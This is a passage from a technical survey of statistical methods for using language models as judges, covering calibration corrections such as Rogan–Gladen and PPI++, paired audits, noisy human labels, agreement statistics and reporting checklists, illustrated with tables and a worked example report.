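Otherwise the new version's judged rate also includes the differential term, the part of the judged difference that comes from changes in the judge's error rates:

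new judged rate = old false-positive rate + old J × new true rate + differential term

Rogan–Gladen subtracts the old false-positive rate and divides by the old J, which leaves

corrected new rate = new true rate + differential term / old J

Without the correction, the error in the comparison is the differential term minus (1 − J) times the true difference. If the old version's rate is known, the correction removes the second part, which is the attenuation, but enlarges the differential term by dividing it by J.

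Suppose the true rate rises from 10 to 12 percent, sensitivity stays at 0.90, and specificity rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The judge's false-positive rate then falls by 0.05. Because 88 percent of answers are now clean, the differential term is −0.05 × 0.88, or −4.4 percentage points.

| | Old version | New version | Difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 12% | +2.0 | |
| Judged rate | 27% | 24% | −3.0 | −5.0 |
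| Corrected with the old error rates | 10% | 5.7% | −4.3 | −6.3 |

The uncorrected comparison has the wrong sign, and the correction makes the error larger. Using the new version's error rates would give the right answer, (0.24 + 0.85 − 1)/0.75 = 0.12. But the evaluator might not notice that the old rates no longer apply, because detecting a change in specificity from 0.80 to 0.85 with 80 percent power takes about 900 labelled clean answers from each version.

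PPI++ can't avoid this problem by using labels from another system. Fiedler shows that the estimate is then unbiased only if λ is 1/J, which makes PPI++ the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. This λ grows as the judge gets worse, whereas with a system's own labels λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies more on the labels. In the running example, λ would be 1.43 with another system's labels, compared with 0.27 with the system's own.

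### A confident answer with the wrong sign

Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. The judge's J was 0.3 on the weaker model and ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 on the stronger one. The shared correction became more biased as the gap in J grew. At the largest gap, it was further from the truth than the uncorrected comparison, and its intervals contained the truth less often. At moderate values of J, even a gap of 0.05 made the shared correction's intervals miss the truth too often. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed much of the bias but gave noisy estimates. PPI++ with each model's own labels stayed close to the intended 95 percent coverage throughout.

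Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3's true accuracy, measured with the answer key, was 4.8 percentage points higher. Two judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
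|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| PPI++, separate calibration, twice the labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

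Correcting Gemma 3's score with Qwen's calibration made a wrong result much worse. The grader, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6 percent of Gemma 3's. The correction counted the extra rejections as wrong answers and divided the shortfall by Qwen's J of 0.38. This put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24 percent, when the true figure was 77 percent.

Both judges accepted the same share of Gemma 3's correct answers, 74.6 percent, which suggests that something about the answers caused the rejections. Gemma 3 may often have chosen the right letter with little or faulty reasoning, which the judges were prompted to reject. If so, the judges were following their instructions, and the error lies in comparing verdicts on reasoning with an answer key that covers only the letter.

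PPI++ got the direction right, but three of its four intervals excluded the true lead. Fiedler describes these estimates as biased upwards. An unlucky split of the questions may explain why they are too high. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled third of the questions, while the true lead comes from the other two-thirds. Both judges used the same labelled questions, and their estimates are too high by similar amounts.

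Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system, along with the difference between the two values. On biology, the intervals for that difference excluded zero with both judges, which is clear evidence against sharing calibration. On mathematics, the intervals included zero, and Gemma 3 was 0.3 points ahead of the other model. But with Mistral Large as judge, shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points (interval 3.0 to 15.6). An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing calibration when the systems are close.

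### The same test on coding agents

Li tested borrowed calibration on the 20 pairs of coding-agent versions from SWE-bench Verified. For each of the three judges, Li measured error rates on the old version's patches and used them to correct the new version's score. The correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse, and the average absolute error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

The formula predicts an error of about this size. The differential term averaged 6.8 points in favor of the newer version, and the judges' median J on these pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38. Dividing 6.8 points by a J of one-third gives about 20 points.

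Some of the increase would occur even if the judges treated all agents alike. In Li's simulations of such judges, the correction increased the average error by a factor of 1.7, because it also divides sampling noise by J and because the versions solved different tasks. The observed factor was 5.2, higher than in any of the 200 simulations. In 35 percent of comparisons, a corrected rate fell below 0 or above 100 percent and Li cut it off at that limit. Excluding these comparisons hardly changed the result. The damage from borrowed calibration also depends strongly on the judge. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding before it had graded every patch, but on the patches that it and the others graded, its error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

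### Labelling both versions

An alternative is a paired audit, in which the evaluator picks tasks at random and gets trusted labels for both versions' outputs on each task. The average difference between the two versions' labels estimates the true difference without any assumption about the judge. PPI++ can then use the judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks to make the estimate more precise.

Li simulated such audits using the test results as trusted labels. With 80 labelled tasks, the labels alone gave a 95 percent interval averaging 14.9 points wide. PPI widened it to 19.8 points. PPI++ narrowed it to 14.2, a 5 percent reduction and roughly the same gain as labelling eight more tasks. The PPI++ intervals contained the true difference 94 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for intervals based only on the judge. On the web-agent data from AgentRewardBench, where the judges were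 more accurate, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13 percent.

The saving is small because two versions of an agent mostly solve and fail the same tasks, so few tasks separate them, while the judge can make mistakes on all of them. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions and its errors average zero whatever the outcomes, Li shows that

gain for a difference = gain for one version × (1 − r) / (1 − rₑ)

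where the gain is the proportional increase in the effective number of labels, r is the correlation between the two versions' results, and rₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. The formula also assumes that results and errors vary equally for both versions. On SWE-bench r was 0.615, so with unrelated errors a comparison would get only 39 percent of the gain for a single version. The observed share was typically 47 percent, partly because the judges tended to make the same mistake on both versions' patches for a task.

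Labelling only the tasks where the judge's two verdicts differ would miss tasks where the verdicts match but one is wrong. Li instead sampled tasks with differing verdicts more often and corrected for the oversampling. The interval was 15.0 points wide, no narrower than with random tasks. Half of the version pairs differed by less than five points, so an audit of 80 tasks often can't show which version is better, with or without a judge.

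### Where should the labels go?

Lee and colleagues argue for shared calibration when the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. One labelled set can then serve many systems and test sets with different true rates, which saves a great deal of labelling. The judge also needs a reasonably high J, and the set needs enough correct and incorrect answers. The approach is most plausible for repeated measurements of one unchanged system, where the same kinds of success and failure keep appearing. It is less plausible for a new version, because developers change a system to make its answers different.

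Fiedler favors calibrating each system separately, which requires a labelled sample from each. If the sample is random, PPI++ is usually better than Rogan–Gladen, which is worth considering mainly when bad answers are too rare for a random sample to contain many. Fiedler also points out that checking whether shared calibration is safe requires labels from every system, which removes much of the expected reduction in labelling.

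Li prefers to label the outputs being compared and to use the judge only to add precision. Fiedler's advice is similar, since PPI++ also uses labels from each system, but Li insists on labelling the same tasks for both versions so that differences in difficulty cancel. The evidence favors this approach when a decision depends on a small difference. A bad judge then does little harm because PPI++ gives it almost no weight, whereas bad calibration borrowed from other outputs can reverse the result. However, the approach requires a new set of labels for every version, and there is no result until they arrive.

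### When the trusted labels are noisy too

All these methods treat the trusted labels as correct, although human raters make mistakes and often disagree. Suppose a panel of annotators has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. When 10 percent of answers are bad, the panel marks 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14 percent, as bad. With a random calibration sample, PPI, PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen would all converge to 14 percent rather than 10, because they correct the judge to match the panel.

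Reusing the calibration can increase the error even if the judge's behavior doesn't change. The table assumes that the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.80, and that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| Panel's labels | 14% | 23% | +9 points |
| Judge, corrected with rates measured on the old version | 14% | 29% | +15 points |

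About a third of the answers that the panel marks as bad in the old version are actually clean. The judge passes most of these, so its sensitivity appears to be 0.68 rather than 0.90, and its J appears to be 0.47 rather than 0.70. Dividing by a J that is too small exaggerates the change. If the panel labelled the new version too, the estimate would slightly understate the change, at 9 points, because the panel's own J is 0.90.

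Human labels can't correct a mistake that people and the judge share. A paired audit doesn't help if that mistake favors one version. For example, if both people and the judge overrate confident answers and only one version writes confidently, the audit will be biased toward that version too.

Li's reference labels show that this concern is realistic. On the web-agent tasks that two experts labelled, the experts agreed 89 percent of the time (kappa 0.78). On SWE-bench, GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of patches that passed the tests but that most judges rejected, and it disagreed with the tests on 49 percent of them. It disputed only 3 percent of the results when the judges and the tests agreed unanimously. When Li used these reviews to recalculate the judges' error rates, their average false-positive rates fell by only 2 to 4 points. But GPT-5.5 may share the judges' biases, so engineers would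 have to review the disputed patches to find out how many of the test labels are wrong.

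## How should agreement and graded results be reported?

Readers can check a graded result only if the evaluators publish the labels, error rates and intervals behind it, but many papers and benchmarks omit these. Rao and Callison-Burch audited the reporting in 24 papers on model graders from 2023 to 2025. Papers with numerical scores mostly reported correlations with human scores, and papers with pairwise comparisons reported agreement or win rates. The audit's summary table lists Cohen's kappa for only one of the 24. Some papers dropped ties, refusals and unreadable replies, while others counted them as one of the valid labels. Almost none presented their handling of these cases as a deliberate choice.

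Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and three annotation studies, and found that no benchmark separates the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions. SWE-bench and τ-bench publish scores without intervals. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line, publishes intervals, but they reflect only repeated runs on the same 89 tasks. For 17 models, those intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. This shows that the published intervals were too narrow for a claim about other tasks or programs, though overlap doesn't prove that two models are equally good.

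### Where the recommendations conflict

Three papers from 2026 list what to report. Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol for checking a judge before use, Rao and Callison-Burch offer a checklist for agreement statistics, and Fiedler offers a checklist for results graded by a model.

| | Norman and colleagues | Rao and Callison-Burch | Fiedler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main figures | Kappa or alpha | Confusion matrix, accuracy and kappa | Sensitivity, specificity and J |
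| Intervals | Not listed | Recommended outside the checklist | Required, with the sources of randomness |
| Repeated runs | At least three | Not listed | Only as a possible part of the interval |
| Answer order | Both orders, with the lean | Not listed | Not listed |
| Ties and abstentions | Not listed | Rates, treatment and coverage | Not listed |
| Comparing systems | Not listed | Not listed | Calibration design and change in J |

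An evaluator could follow most of the advice in all three lists, but some of it conflicts. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature zero, with stored replies turned off. Anand's calculations showed that repeating every item is a poor use of a budget, and temperature zero can hide how close some verdicts are to a coin toss. Repeating a sample of items at the settings used in the evaluation is enough to measure the noise.

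Norman and colleagues also recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels. In their data, 11 of 21 judges moved four or more places in the rankings between benchmarks. That is a good reason not to trust a single benchmark, but it also casts doubt on whether two public benchmarks can predict how a judge will do on a new task. Measuring error rates on answers from the systems under comparison, as Fiedler advises, gives more direct evidence. Public benchmarks are still useful for drawing up a shortlist of judges.

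The papers also disagree about thresholds. Under Norman and colleagues' protocol, a judge with test-retest reliability above 0.95 should be called reliable only if its lean is also below 0.10. Fiedler treats J and its change between systems as warning signs, not as tests a judge can pass. Fiedler's approach is safer because the effect of a lean depends on the design. A lean matters far more when one system's answer always comes first than when the judge sees both orders. Reports should also include the flip rate, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the lean.

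None of the three lists includes agreement between the human raters or whether the graders knew which system wrote each answer. If annotators know which version is new, their expectations may shift only that version's grades, which is differential error. Hiding system names from annotators and removing them from a model judge's prompt prevents this, although a recognisable style can still reveal the system.

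Some reports also omit details about the program that reads the verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats an auditable procedure as one part of a judge's reliability. Such a procedure records whether the program could read each verdict, what it did when it couldn't, and any intermediate verdicts.

### Kappa or Youden's J?

Norman and colleagues want kappa as the main figure, while Collot and colleagues prefer J, or balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues also object to F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flags that are correct), because it depends on which label counts as positive. In the table of 100 answers from the second section, F1 is 0.67 if "present" is the positive label and 0.97 if "absent" is, while J is 0.50 in both cases.

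The choice between kappa and J is harder. The table shows two illustrative judges, the one from the running example and a more cautious one. Each judge's error rates are the same on the old and new versions of a chatbot, but the true rate of the fault rises from 10 percent in the old version to 20 percent in the new one.

| Illustrative judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Kappa at a 10% rate | Judged rise | Answers needed per version |
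|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 7.0 points | About 675 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 4.9 points | About 500 |

The last column gives the sample size for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. J favors the judge from the running example, which preserves more of the true rise. But the cautious judge raises so few false alarms that its judged rates vary less from sample to sample, and it detects the rise with fewer answers. J measures how much a judge shrinks a difference, but not how much sampling noise surrounds what is left. The phi coefficient combines the two:

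answers needed ≈ answers needed with a perfect grader / phi²

Kappa ranks these two judges correctly because it was calculated at a realistic rate of faulty answers. On a calibration set with equal numbers of faulty and clean answers, kappa equals J and would reverse the ranking.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the confusion matrix, the table of true and false positives and negatives. This largely settles the dispute, because readers can calculate kappa, J or phi from the matrix's four counts and recalculate them for a different rate of the fault. To compare systems, they need one matrix for each.

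### Matching the statistic to the claim

| Claim | Figures that support it | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of answers have the fault | Sensitivity, specificity, corrected rate with interval | J or kappa |
| This particular answer has the fault | Precision at the actual rate of the fault | Accuracy |
| These ten chatbots rank in this order | Agreement with reference scores across chatbots, intervals for the gaps | Agreement on single answers |
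| The new version is worse than the old one | Error rates for each version, change in J, paired interval for the difference | One J for both versions |

J alone is not enough to interpret an absolute rate. An illustrative judge with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95 has a J of 0.70, the same as the judge in the running example. When the true rate is 10 percent, the reported rate is 12 percent with the illustrative judge and 27 percent with the one in the running example. J is more informative about differences between rates. If the true rate doubles to 20 percent and the judges' error rates stay the same, both reported rates rise by 7 points.

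A judge that is too strict can still rank systems correctly if it is equally strict with all of them. Evaluators should therefore compare the systems' average scores with reference scores. But a high rank correlation may come mostly from systems that are far apart, as in the companionship study by Singh and colleagues, so a claim about two particular systems needs error rates for those two.

Evaluators who use a rubric with several criteria should also report how they aggregated agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of an easy criterion, met 80 percent of the time with a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one, met 5 percent of the time with a kappa of 0.2. They put the kappa for the pooled verdicts at about 0.85, while the average of the two kappas is 0.55. Combining the criteria into one pass or fail per answer can give a third figure. They recommend reporting all three when a rubric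 has more than a handful of criteria. If every answer gets the same label on a criterion, they advise reporting the counts and marking the coefficient as not applicable, because dropping the criterion or entering a zero would distort the average.

### How precise is an agreement figure?

A kappa is an estimate from a sample, and small samples give very wide confidence intervals. When the two labels are equally common and kappa is 0.60, Rao and Callison-Burch give its variance as 0.64 divided by the number of items. With 50 items, the standard error is √(0.64/50) = 0.11, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.38 to 0.82, so the judge could be poor or excellent.

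The intervals are even wider for a rare fault. The last column uses the standard large-sample formula for a fault that both graders mark in 10 percent of answers. All the figures are illustrative and assume a measured kappa of 0.60.

| Items | Labels equally common | Fault in 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 to 0.82 | 0.22 to 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| 800 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.69 |

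With 50 items and a rate of 10 percent, each grader marks only five answers as faulty, too few for the formula to be reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates kappa for each. The middle 95 percent of those values form the confidence interval.

The program should draw whole items, not single decisions, because one misreading of an answer can cause errors on several criteria. Suppose a judge checks 50 answers against eight criteria each, making 400 decisions. If errors on the same answer correlate at 0.3, those decisions carry about as much information as 400/(1 + 7 × 0.3), or 129, independent ones. Around a kappa of 0.60, drawing single decisions would give an interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.68, while drawing whole answers with all eight verdicts would give about 0.46 to 0.74.

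The same problem arises when many items share a prompt. Norman and colleagues ranked judges on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons drawn from 80 questions, or about 30 per question. Judges next to each other in the ranking differed by less than 0.01 in kappa on average. A confidence interval for such a gap should be computed by resampling the questions and keeping all the judges' verdicts on each question together. Fiedler likewise recommends keeping answers paired when two systems respond to the same prompts, and stating whether the interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, the calibration labels, repeated judge runs or some combination.

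### Why "substantial agreement" settles little

Many papers translate kappa into words. On the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above 0.80 "almost perfect". The interval from 50 items, 0.38 to 0.82, includes values from all four categories. The judge in the running example has substantial agreement with the reference if half the answers are faulty but only fair agreement if a tenth are, although its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases.

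Even a precise kappa can't show whether a particular difference is real. Suppose half the answers from each of two versions of a chatbot are faulty, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.98 on both versions but a specificity of 0.98 on the old one and 0.94 on the new one. Its kappa is almost perfect on both, at 0.96 on the old version and 0.92 on the new one, yet it reports a 2-point rise in the share of faulty answers that didn't happen. The judge in the running example has only fair agreement, but it gets the direction of a real rise right.

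Calculating how far the judge's error rates would have to move to produce the reported result is more useful than giving kappa a verbal label, which cannot rule out such a change. In the running example, the judged rate rose from 27 to 34 percent. If the true rate stayed at 10 percent and sensitivity did not change, the false-positive rate must have risen by 0.07/0.90, or 7.8 points. With labels for about 350 clean answers from each version, an evaluator can measure the change in the false-positive rate to within about 6 points. A measured change near zero would therefore rule out a rise in false positives as the explanation for the whole increase.

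### Can the judge stand in for a human rater?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the fixed cut-off with a comparison between the judge and the people it would replace. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one annotator at a time and measures, on each item, how well that person and the judge each match the remaining annotators. For each annotator, it compares two shares:

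judge's share = share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the annotator does

annotator's share = share of items on which the annotator matches the others at least as well as the judge does

A tie counts towards both the judge's share and the annotator's. The judge beats an annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for testing several of them.

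Because of the allowance, a judge can pass even if it is worse than the people it replaces. Suppose the judge does better than an expert on 20 percent of items, worse on 30 percent, and ties on the rest. Ties count for both, so their shares are 70 and 80 percent. This gap is smaller than the allowance of 0.2, so the judge will beat that expert on the test if there are enough items.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten data sets. At least one model passed on nine of the data sets with at least one prompting method, but none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval with the plain prompt. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old.

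The test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which crowdsourced data rarely allow. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove that requirement. Their program repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panels with alpha for the all-human ones:

allowed loss in alpha = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

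If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha is allowed to be up to 0.04 lower. The judge passes if a test at the 5 percent level rules out a larger drop. In simulations and on real data, about 100 items were often enough for this test. Estimating alpha itself precisely would take more items, but the two panels label the same items and share two of every three labels, so much of the sampling error cancels when their alphas are compared.

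Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets. With a prompt that asked for reasoning first, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set. When each judge used its best prompt, the figure rose to 95, but some of that gain may be luck, because the same items were used to choose the prompt and to test it. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 sets. Results depended heavily on the task. On one set of restaurant reviews every judge passed, and on a set about persuasion none did. On one set of images with independent correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

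Omar and colleagues do use a cut-off, advising against the test when human alpha is below 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1. It sometimes passed below 0.1, because the test allows more loss when people disagree more. This cut-off is better justified than a general label because it guards against a known failure of a specific test.

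Both tests assess a judge by how well it matches the panel, so they can't detect a mistake that the panel and the judge share. They also pool the answers of all systems, so a judge could match people well overall and still score one chatbot too high. A pass therefore supports using the judge as an additional rater but doesn't validate a small difference between two systems.

Stress tests can reveal other faults. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research institute RAND that generates such tests for any combination of judge model and rubric. In the paper's preliminary results, no combination was robust throughout, and small changes in format or wording caused failures. Such a tool can rule out a fragile judge with little effort before an evaluation begins, but it doesn't replace labels for the systems being compared.

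### A worked report

The report below applies this advice to the running example, the claim that a change to a chatbot made it agree with users' factual mistakes more often. Every number, date and name in it is illustrative.

> Two chatbot versions answered the same 1,000 prompts. Judge A (version of 1 September 2026, prompt in the appendix) graded each answer separately, in shuffled order, without system names. We used the majority verdict from three runs, and every verdict was readable. Judge A flagged 27% of old answers and 34% of new ones. Three annotators, also blind to the version, labelled both answers to 400 random prompts (alpha 0.78, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.83). Against their majority label, Judge A had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on both versions (change in J 0.00, interval −0.13 to 0.13). Using labels from both versions, we estimate the rise at 10 points with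 PPI++ (interval 6 to 14). Judge B, from another company, flagged 17.5% of old answers and 25% of new ones, and its corrected rise is also 10 points (6 to 14). All intervals come from resampling whole prompts and don't cover errors that the annotators share.
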